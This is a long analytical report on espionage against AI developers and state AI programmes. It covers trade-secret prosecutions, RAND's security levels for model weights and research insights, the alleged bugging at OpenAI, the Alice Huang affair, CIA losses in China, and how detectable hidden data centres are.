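Long before Ding's acquittal, critics had accused American prosecutors of seeing Chinese espionage where there was none. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritize cases of Chinese economic espionage and other threats to national security. Many of the cases involved other allegations, such as that academics had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants.

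Prosecutors accused one of those academics, the Tennessee engineering professor Anming Hu, of defrauding NASA by concealing his ties to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in 2021, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer said the FBI had been so intent on finding economic espionage that it "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

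That December, MIT Technology Review published a count of all the cases it could find. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of those charged. The final conviction rate was bound to be higher because some cases were still open. But the number of collapsed cases against academics was already embarrassing for the department.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen, who had reviewed it, said that genuine national security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work and that he had found no sign they acted out of bias. He conceded that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. The department would continue to prosecute espionage under a broader strategy that also covered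 Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Ding's case looked like the kind the department wanted to keep, because it involved an important company and technology and there was plenty of evidence of copying. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features but were less blatant. But at a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

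So far the courts have supported part of the prosecution and part of the criticism. The jury and the judge agreed that Ding stole trade secrets, which separates him from defendants such as Hu. But Chhabria thought the government overreached when it presented the theft as a service to the Chinese state.

### What xAI could not show about OpenAI

Companies that sue over departing staff face a similar problem of proof. In August 2025 xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said he had admitted taking files. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

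In its later suit against OpenAI, which Lin dismissed for good in June 2026, xAI needed facts about OpenAI's own conduct. Besides inducement, xAI could have tried to show that OpenAI acquired or used a secret that it knew, or had reason to know, was stolen. Lin did not rule on whether Li took anything. xAI's claim against Li is a separate case.

A company in xAI's position can often search its own systems to find out what an employee copied. Any messages showing what a rival asked for would be on the rival's systems, and the company usually cannot demand them until a judge has allowed the suit to proceed. Prosecutors can get search warrants, and in Ding's case they had his computers and accounts. Like xAI, though, they had much better evidence of the copying than of whom it was meant to benefit.

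### The same file, three recipients

An engineer who copies a document describing a cheaper way to train a model commits trade secret theft if she wants it for her own start-up, because the statute covers an economic benefit to anyone except the owner, including the thief. The theft becomes economic espionage only if she intends or knows that a foreign state will benefit too. Chhabria's 2025 ruling suggests that a plan to sell the resulting service to government bodies could be enough, if she already has the plan when she copies the document.

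If she takes the file to a private competitor, she again commits theft. The competitor is also guilty if it knows the file is stolen. The theft might be espionage if a government owns or sponsors the competitor, but not merely because the competitor is based abroad.

If she takes it to an institute that she knows a foreign government controls, the crime is economic espionage, which carries a heavier penalty because of the harm to the country. Her employer loses the same file in all three cases. The employer might suffer least when the file goes to the institute, which may have no product to sell, and most when it goes to the private competitor, which wants the same customers.

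This scheme works only if private firms and the state are separate. A competitor might receive the file for its own use and hand it to an intelligence agency a year later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a company could find it hard to refuse a request for the file. The state would then have the secret, but nobody would have committed economic espionage, because the engineer intended to help only the competitor.

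Prosecutors could try to close this gap by arguing that anyone who steals for a Chinese firm knows that the state may benefit. Almost every theft for a Chinese company would then be espionage, including theft by people who only wanted a better job. That reading is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's distinction between the Chinese government and China as a country, and it would revive the complaints about the China Initiative. There is probably no clear way to apply the two offences to a country whose government can call on its companies at will.

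State ownership does not guarantee a conviction either. Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, was the first such company to be charged under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors alleged that it paid Walter Liew, an engineer in California, about $28 million under contracts through which he supplied stolen DuPont methods for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes how the group spent years disputing whether the summons had been properly delivered and claiming immunity as a foreign state.

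The Ninth Circuit rejected the immunity claims. A company has statutory immunity only if a foreign state directly owns most of it, but it can be a "foreign instrumentality" for the espionage offence if a government sponsors or dominates it. Pangang could therefore be tried as an instrumentality of the Chinese state without having a state's immunity. Liew was in California, where US authorities could arrest him, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. US prosecutors dropped the case against Pangang in July 2026, a week after the trial began, and gave no reason.

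### Spying for security and spying for profit

Governments spy on each other, and few claim that international law forbids it. The United States has long argued that a state may spy to protect its security but not to make its companies richer. A presidential directive of January 2014 barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. That May, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel.

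China objected that the United States was doing much the same. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at the headquarters of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Their reports drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and to understand its equipment well enough to spy on other countries that bought it. According to Der Spiegel, the NSA also obtained source code for Huawei's products.

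The White House replied that the United States did not pass such intelligence to American companies. That was consistent with the American rule, but it gave Huawei little reassurance, because the company could not check where its source code went. China demanded an explanation. After the United States charged Chinese officers, China accused it of a double standard and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The rule also favors the United States, whose companies are ahead and have less to gain from stealing.

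In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping nevertheless announced a joint commitment that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 leaders endorsed a similar rule two months later.

The evidence that the commitment changed China's behaviour is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment, so the criminal charges, the publicity or Xi's reorganisation of the military may explain it better. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with hacking dozens of companies. It linked them to China's Ministry of State Security and said China had broken its commitment, which China denied.

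The commitment would not have covered Ding, because it applies only to theft by cyber means and he was an employee copying files he had permission to see. It also depends on the purpose of the theft, which is a weak test for AI because one model can serve both an army and a business. A government could take a rival's model weights for intelligence analysis without breaking the commitment, and later let a domestic developer study them. The victim could not know at the time of the theft that this would happen, and the government might not have decided yet.

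## How intelligence services reach AI companies

Ding's job at Google gave him access to the files he took, so he did not have to break in. An intelligence service can get the same kind of access by recruiting an employee, and an AI developer has many people the service could approach.

Frontier developers hire quickly and from all over the world. They can check references and criminal records, but they lack the investigators and intelligence files that governments can use to vet people for security clearances. They can dismiss and sue an employee who betrays them, but only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. Developers also share knowledge widely among their staff so that people don't waste time repeating what their colleagues have tried. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers value open discussion and may not realise which details are secret. Some work takes place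 at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where the employer has little control over who is listening.

AI developers also rely on open-source software written and maintained by outsiders, and on equipment from many suppliers in their offices and data centres. An attacker who compromises one of those suppliers may not need to approach the developer at all. According to RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, commercial models also have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The study introduced the scale that officials and journalists now use to judge developers' security.

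### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights. These range from exploiting software flaws and using stolen passwords to compromising suppliers, breaking into buildings, and bribing or threatening staff. The researchers included a method if there was evidence of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several knew of nonpublic cases.

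The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic defences, so the scores describe attackers' abilities, not how well any AI developer protects itself. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes, mainly state agencies. The experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, and few of them could have seen the best methods states use.

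Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, using 20 experts who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 or answered in writing. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier study and six new ones. Most of the new ones exist because people can see, say or remember an insight. For example, a former employee may take it to another job, or a stranger may draw it out of a researcher in conversation.

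The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even an amateur with a budget of $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that many of these attacks depend more on the target's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Some, such as training an agent for years and then getting them hired, require a capable organisation.

These ratings are informed guesses. Only three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers combined the answers into a score. A high score means that many experts thought an attack could work, but it doesn't measure how often anyone tries it.

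### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level that should stop it. A defence belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, and each level includes all the defences from the levels below it. The table's last column gives examples of measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add to protect insights.

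| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic tools for detecting intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Only teams that need sensitive research receive it |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Formal compartments, monitoring for disloyal staff, no personal devices for research |
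| 4 | Leading intelligence services in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, a duty to report relationships |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A level 4 system can likely stop most, but not all, standard operations by leading intelligence services, and the top states can each mount more than 100 of these a year. If ten such operations target one developer and each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. RAND is less confident about level 5, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim that such a system would stop most top-priority operations.

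Weights are easier to protect than insights because they are larger. One of RAND's level 4 measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice. A five-kilobyte description of a training method would take about five milliseconds.

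Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentation to protect insights, dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part their job requires. This is an informal habit at level 2, but at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That is a serious problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

RAND does not estimate the price of the top security levels. Much of the burden would be slower research and restrictions that staff might not accept, such as travel limits and checks on what they publish. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up, and a company might need the government's help with both. The experts largely agreed that strong security was necessary against states and that these measures would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the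 disruption. Those from intelligence mostly considered advanced physical security essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

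Level 3 is meant to stop criminals and disloyal employees, so a company just below it can't fully rely on its defences even against them. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

The gap between level 3 and level 4 matters more than the exact rating. RAND did not intend its levels as a complete standard, so two assessors could reasonably rate the same company differently. The reported rating also concerns weights, which a developer may protect better than its insights, so it doesn't show how easily a spy could learn OpenAI's or Anthropic's training methods.

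Anthropic replied that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

Intelligence services may have had a new reason to target both companies that week. The National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign services may already be storing encrypted messages they cannot yet read. If so, a model that helps break the encryption would be immediately useful to them, even if they had no interest in building AI.

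### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a device in an executive conference room. It was a model that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the device, earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in company shares.

Prosecutors allege Alfozan wanted to record what OpenAI's leaders said to each other and to outsiders. Meetings in the room often covered research, product plans, commercial partnerships and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He allegedly had more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI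 a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Prosecutors also say he sorted the files by date and subject, and his phone contained a photo of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

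He is also accused of repeatedly asking Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that internal AI tools may reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff. The public allegations don't show whether Codex did so here.

The court filings describe several Saudi contacts. A member of the royal family urged Alfozan to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. He agreed but said he would wait until his shares vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors say he was in touch with communications ministry officials, including the minister, in August and September. After his arrest, his wife and baby flew out of the United States on tickets a Saudi military official had bought. The Saudi consulate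 in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

None of this establishes that a Saudi official asked for the recordings or received them. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had a role at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. He had spoken publicly about wanting to return to Saudi Arabia, and the minister attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Someone in that position would probably know Saudi officials whether or not he was spying for them. In October, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

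Saudi Arabia has used employees of an American technology company before. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. That makes the suspicion about Alfozan reasonable, but he may have had quite different motives. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government and portray him as a tinkerer who went too far out of curiosity.

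By late November the government's public case for espionage looked weaker than its first statements had suggested. Prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of spying, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. They did say that the engineer's computer contained trade secret material, but that alone does not prove theft. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

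The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His trial on the recording charge is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. He faces up to five years in prison.

OpenAI staff found the device about two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it, and the company used AI to help identify him. But investigators recovered recordings from throughout September, and OpenAI found no files on the device's memory card. If the allegations are true, an employee with cheap equipment recorded the company's meetings for weeks before anyone noticed. He would belong to RAND's third class of attacker, which level 3 is supposed to stop.

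### Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang

Most frontier developers depend on Nvidia's chips, so a spy at Nvidia could be useful without approaching a developer. In spring 2026, a memo about Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated among senior US officials. It cited intelligence that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, had recruited her to collect information on him, according to Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, in *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. The ministry supposedly wanted to learn more about American AI chips, and may also have wanted Nvidia to press for permission to sell its most advanced chips to China.

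Alice Huang had an obvious business reason to meet Jensen Huang. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected smuggling to China. Jensen Huang first described their relationship as normal contact with a customer, and acknowledged an affair only after The New York Times reported that US surveillance of her had detected him.

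Alice Huang was in contact with an officer of China's spy agency from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, according to people who described US intelligence reports to Swan, Barnes and Haberman (2026) for *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair*. Officials also have evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the agency. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. If both accounts are right, her contact with the agency continued for about a year after her official role at Megaspeed ended.

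Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, so contact with an intelligence officer does not by itself show that someone is an agent. A businesswoman who took the ministry's calls might have been an agent, a reluctant source or someone trying to protect her company. The memo's claim that the ministry recruited her is stronger, but outsiders cannot assess it because the intelligence behind it is secret.

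The claim that the aim was influence is even harder to test, because Nvidia earns more if it can sell more chips to China, so its chief executive had good reason to argue for looser export controls regardless of his private life. Successful influence could still have been worth more to China than a stolen chip design, because it would have given China finished chips.

American officials disagree about the case. IBTimes Australia's *Alice Huang Tied to China Spy Agency's Secret Chip Team* reports that some in the office of the Director of National Intelligence consider it an overstatement to call Alice Huang a spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. A Taiwanese newspaper reported that she belonged to a special chip team inside the ministry, but nobody has independently verified this. China called the allegations "purely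 unsubstantiated", and Nvidia has denied wrongdoing. Alice Huang and Kang did not respond to requests for comment.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after a further report about an affair with a subordinate, so his departure doesn't confirm the espionage allegation. On 22 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the investigation of Alice Huang and her company was continuing, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO scandal* (2026).

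RAND's level 4 would require staff to report relationships of this kind. The rule depends on honesty and is especially hard to enforce against a chief executive, because the people who receive the report may work for him.

### Operations that stay hidden

The public learned of one of these cases because a routine check turned up a device, and of the other because officials talked to reporters about secret intelligence. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leaked documents later showed that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

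We therefore cannot infer from known cases how often intelligence services succeed against AI companies, or which methods they use most. Someone may find a hidden device, but a researcher who says too much over dinner may not even realise it, so conversations are probably underrepresented in any list of cases. The time it took to discover known devices is also misleading. OpenAI found its device within days, but in 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not discover it until 1952, so a list of known Soviet bugs made in 1950 would have left it out.

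The public record can also make the threat look larger than it is. Alfozan may have had no connection with any intelligence service, and officials may conclude that Alice Huang was not an agent. Counting both as foreign operations would overstate what is known, even though other operations have surely gone unnoticed.

### What the government can do for a company

A government often learns of a threat before the company does, because only the government can monitor foreign intelligence officers. It can then give the target a defensive briefing, a warning that someone close to them has links to a foreign service. According to Khaleej Times' *US tracks Alice Huang’s contacts with China ministry during Nvidia affair* (2026), US officials had been monitoring Alice Huang's contacts with a Chinese ministry for more than a year but never gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing about her.

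One reason to wait may have been that a warning could have revealed the surveillance to her and ended a useful source of intelligence. Politics also seems to have mattered. Officials said that advisers told President Trump at least twice about her links to the ministry and her relationship with Jensen Huang, and that he made clear he did not want to intervene. They said he regarded Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy. Trump denies that anyone in his government told him of intelligence that she was a Chinese asset.

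FBI director Kash Patel has called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The FBI reportedly has too few counterintelligence staff for that work, though the bureau denies this.

Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with developers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Developers could meet much of level 3 on their own, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. Beyond that, they would probably need the government to help vet their staff, and would have to accept its judgment about who could work on their most sensitive research.

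## Why a state programme is harder to collect against

A government can investigate everyone who applies to work on its own AI programme, keep foreign intelligence officers under surveillance, and imprison staff who leak secrets, whereas it can only help a company to do these things. A national AI programme, meaning AI development that a state directs, funds or protects as its own, should therefore be a harder target than a company such as OpenAI. The argument is mostly sound, but parts of it hold only for programmes of modest size.

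### Three meanings of "harder"

A state programme can be harder to collect against because access takes more effort. A competitor can try out a company's product for a few dollars, while an intelligence service may spend years recruiting one official who knows about a military programme. The results can also be less reliable, since the collector may have no product, price or set of accounts to check a report against. Finally, those who are caught can face heavier punishment. Linwei Ding was sentenced to a year less one day for stealing Google's secrets, while someone who spies on a state may be executed.

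These difficulties don't always occur together. A satellite photograph of a guarded military site costs about as much as one of a commercial data centre, and nobody risks prison by taking it, but the analyst will probably know less about what is inside the military site. An official who volunteers secrets is easy to recruit but may be a double agent. Heavy punishment tends to make the other difficulties worse, because it frightens off potential sources, and a service with few sources can't check one against another.

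The argument has six premises:

1. A state can classify its work, vet and isolate its staff, and imprison those who disclose secrets.
2. It has a counterintelligence service.
3. Its programme leaves few traces in the market, because it has no customers, investors or public product.
4. AI work has weaker or more ambiguous physical signs than work on nuclear weapons or missiles.
5. A state can deceive outsiders.
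6. Outsiders often want to know what leaders intend, and no stolen file can settle that.

### Classification, vetting and prison

A state can impose security measures that companies struggle to introduce. The highest of RAND's five security levels calls for security clearances and on-site living quarters, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reach only about the third level. A state can also forbid staff to travel or publish, and can punish disclosure without proving that the information was a trade secret. An American developer can do little to stop an engineer from taking years of experience to a rival.

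The best objection is that most of the expertise is in companies, among people whom a government might refuse to clear. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a standard US background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. An American programme would have to wait for these researchers, do without them or lower its standards. SCSP, an American think tank, reports in its chapter *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* that US intelligence agencies already turn away many qualified candidates who have lived in China. China might find vetting easier if it staffed a programme mainly with its own citizens.

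Secrecy may also come too late, because researchers who join from a company bring methods that their former colleagues still know, and the equipment may already be compromised. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that if the United States built a national project from existing components, it could bring Chinese means of surveillance or sabotage into the data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. The premise that a state programme is harder to collect against therefore fits a mature programme with its own staff and suppliers better than one that a government hastily assembles from private companies.

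### How China dismantled a CIA network

The CIA's losses in China show what a counterintelligence service can do. By 2010 the agency had sources in the Chinese military, the Communist Party and the intelligence services, according to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. The agency's information about the inner workings of the Chinese government was the best it had been in years. Some sources were Chinese citizens who the CIA believed had become disillusioned with official corruption.

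The information began to dry up at the end of that year. By the end of 2012 China had killed at least a dozen sources, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all, according to The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the affair. Three former officials said the Chinese shot one man in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) later put the number of people executed at around 30, including some close to the sources.

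American investigators disagreed bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA. Others blamed careless officers who took the same routes to the same meeting places, or who met sources in a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and employed the waiters.

The 2018 account put most of the blame on the system the CIA used to exchange messages with its sources. The agency gave new recruits a temporary version, in case one of them turned out to be a double agent, and used a separate main system with people it trusted. The two were supposed to be unconnected, but when the FBI and NSA tested the temporary system, they found that an expert with access to it could get into the main one. The CIA had imported the system from the Middle East, where its opponents watched the internet less closely. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct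 CIA covert communications* (2022) independently supported the view that the technology was at fault.

A traitor probably contributed too. The former CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee received hundreds of thousands of dollars from Chinese intelligence, according to court documents, and later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. But the CIA compartmented its information, and former officials said Lee would not have known the sources' identities.

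No company could have responded as China did. The Ministry of State Security formed a task force with the military's signals intelligence branch to break into the system. China could also watch internet traffic across the country, follow American officers around Beijing and arrest the people they met. Collection became harder because the CIA lost a network that had taken years to build. Its information deteriorated, and its sources died.

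The same case also provides the best objection, which is that a state with strong counterintelligence can still have plenty of officials willing to betray it. The CIA had penetrated the Chinese state for years before 2010, and a more careful service might have kept many of its sources.

The CIA says it is recovering. An official told CNN that the agency's Mandarin recruitment videos had produced new sources and that China's "wall isn't perfect" (Cohen, 2026, *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*). The agency declined to give CBS News any numbers (*CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*). China's Ministry of State Security says the CIA's networks have suffered a "fatal blow", according to *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times. Neither account is neutral,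 because the CIA wants potential volunteers to feel safe and the ministry wants to frighten them.

### A programme without customers

Lawful monitoring works well on companies because they have to sell, hire and raise money. A state programme that sells nothing gives outsiders no model to test or distil. It has no shareholders who expect accounts, and the government can exempt it from public permits. Epoch AI finds and assesses data centres using satellite images, news, permits and company disclosures. For a secret state site, satellite images might be the only one of these sources available.

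A state can also close the airspace over its sites. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes a propeller plane that made several passes over xAI's data centre in Memphis while the passengers took photographs. Over a military site, the pilot would need the state's permission or would risk interception.

China has been closing many kinds of public sources. It has long been a hard target, meaning that reliable secret information about it is unusually difficult to get. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, argued that open information was becoming scarce as well. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, interviewed specialists in government, universities, the press and business.

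| Source of information on China | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times correspondents in the country | 12 in 2008 | 2 in 2024 |
| American students in the country | 15,000 a year in the early 2010s | 700 in 2023 |
| Share of top-level policy documents that ministries published | 88% in 2015 | 68% in 2022 |
| Foreign correspondents whose sources faced harassment, questioning or detention | 25% in 2021 | Nearly 40% in 2022 |

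Several of the closures affect the records an analyst would use to look for an AI programme. The government withheld its new five-year plan for science and innovation. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an archive of academic journals, conference papers and theses. Access partly returned in 2024, but some journals related to national security stayed closed. Regulators also told data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents and procurement documents. These records could show who is buying equipment for a data centre and who owns the buyer.

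Analysts can lose access to an open source by citing it publicly. Two Washington think tanks cited Chinese material in studies of security risks, and Beijing then restricted access to it. Other China analysts criticised the think tanks for naming the material. Victor suggested that US agencies should sometimes protect public sources as they protect secret ones.

But China is less opaque than these figures suggest. Victor was comparing the present with the 2000s and early 2010s, which analysts remember as the best period for open information on China. Conditions under Mao were far worse. He thought a massive amount of Chinese material was still available and that US intelligence almost certainly made too little use of it. His study is also about China in general rather than AI, and Chinese AI companies still publish models and papers.

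Even a programme with no customers has suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and records could reveal a hidden data centre. Companies do not always leave market traces either, as with the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a hidden data centre would give away

Nuclear tests and missile launches leave signs, such as radioactive particles in the air or a rocket's path, that have few innocent explanations. AI training uses electricity and produces heat, but so does every other kind of computing. This ambiguity would also help a company hide a site, but it matters more for a state programme because outsiders have less other evidence about it.

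Large sites are still hard to hide because they need massive chillers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre would have to be to escape notice. They measured size in H100-equivalents, as Epoch does.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What stands outside | Can a satellite pick it out? |
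|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are odd for such a small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

The threshold of 10,000 is based on one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

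The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state concealed it, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought the upper end would be difficult. Chip records give a rough limit on anything larger. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

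A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out a training run slightly larger than Grok 4's, the largest known in mid-2026. In 90 days it could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, by the same calculation that gave 6.3 × 10^27 for OpenAI's Abilene site. Developers with the largest sites could carry out much larger runs, since Abilene and Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Musk's company SpaceXAI, each have more than ten times as much computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

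The state would need a good hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre on the seabed could in principle operate unseen. Satellites would probably detect it, though, while ships were laying its cables or when it needed repairs. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, and one in an ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because lorries and workers attract no attention there.

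Electricity use does not reliably reveal a state's AI site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power such a site without the public grid. If the site used the grid, an analyst would still have to distinguish it from other heavy users. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines have a similarly steady demand.

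A state that put everything it had into AI could hardly hide the project, though outsiders might still misjudge its purpose. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a US national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, the equipment alone would need about 22 GW. That is more than a third of France's generating capacity, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

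Forecasters disagree about how much a state could hide between these extremes. The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could secretly set aside if it began a year before a hypothetical future agreement with the United States to slow AI development. Its 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. That is more than Colossus 2 has now, but the scenario assumes a world with many more chips. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

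### Decoys and false reports

A state can mislead collectors as well as hide things from them. It could fill a decoy hall with idle machines, or let a spy it has already identified copy a forged plan. One theory about the CIA's losses is that a double agent run by China's Ministry of State Security received the temporary communications system from his American handler and passed it to the ministry.

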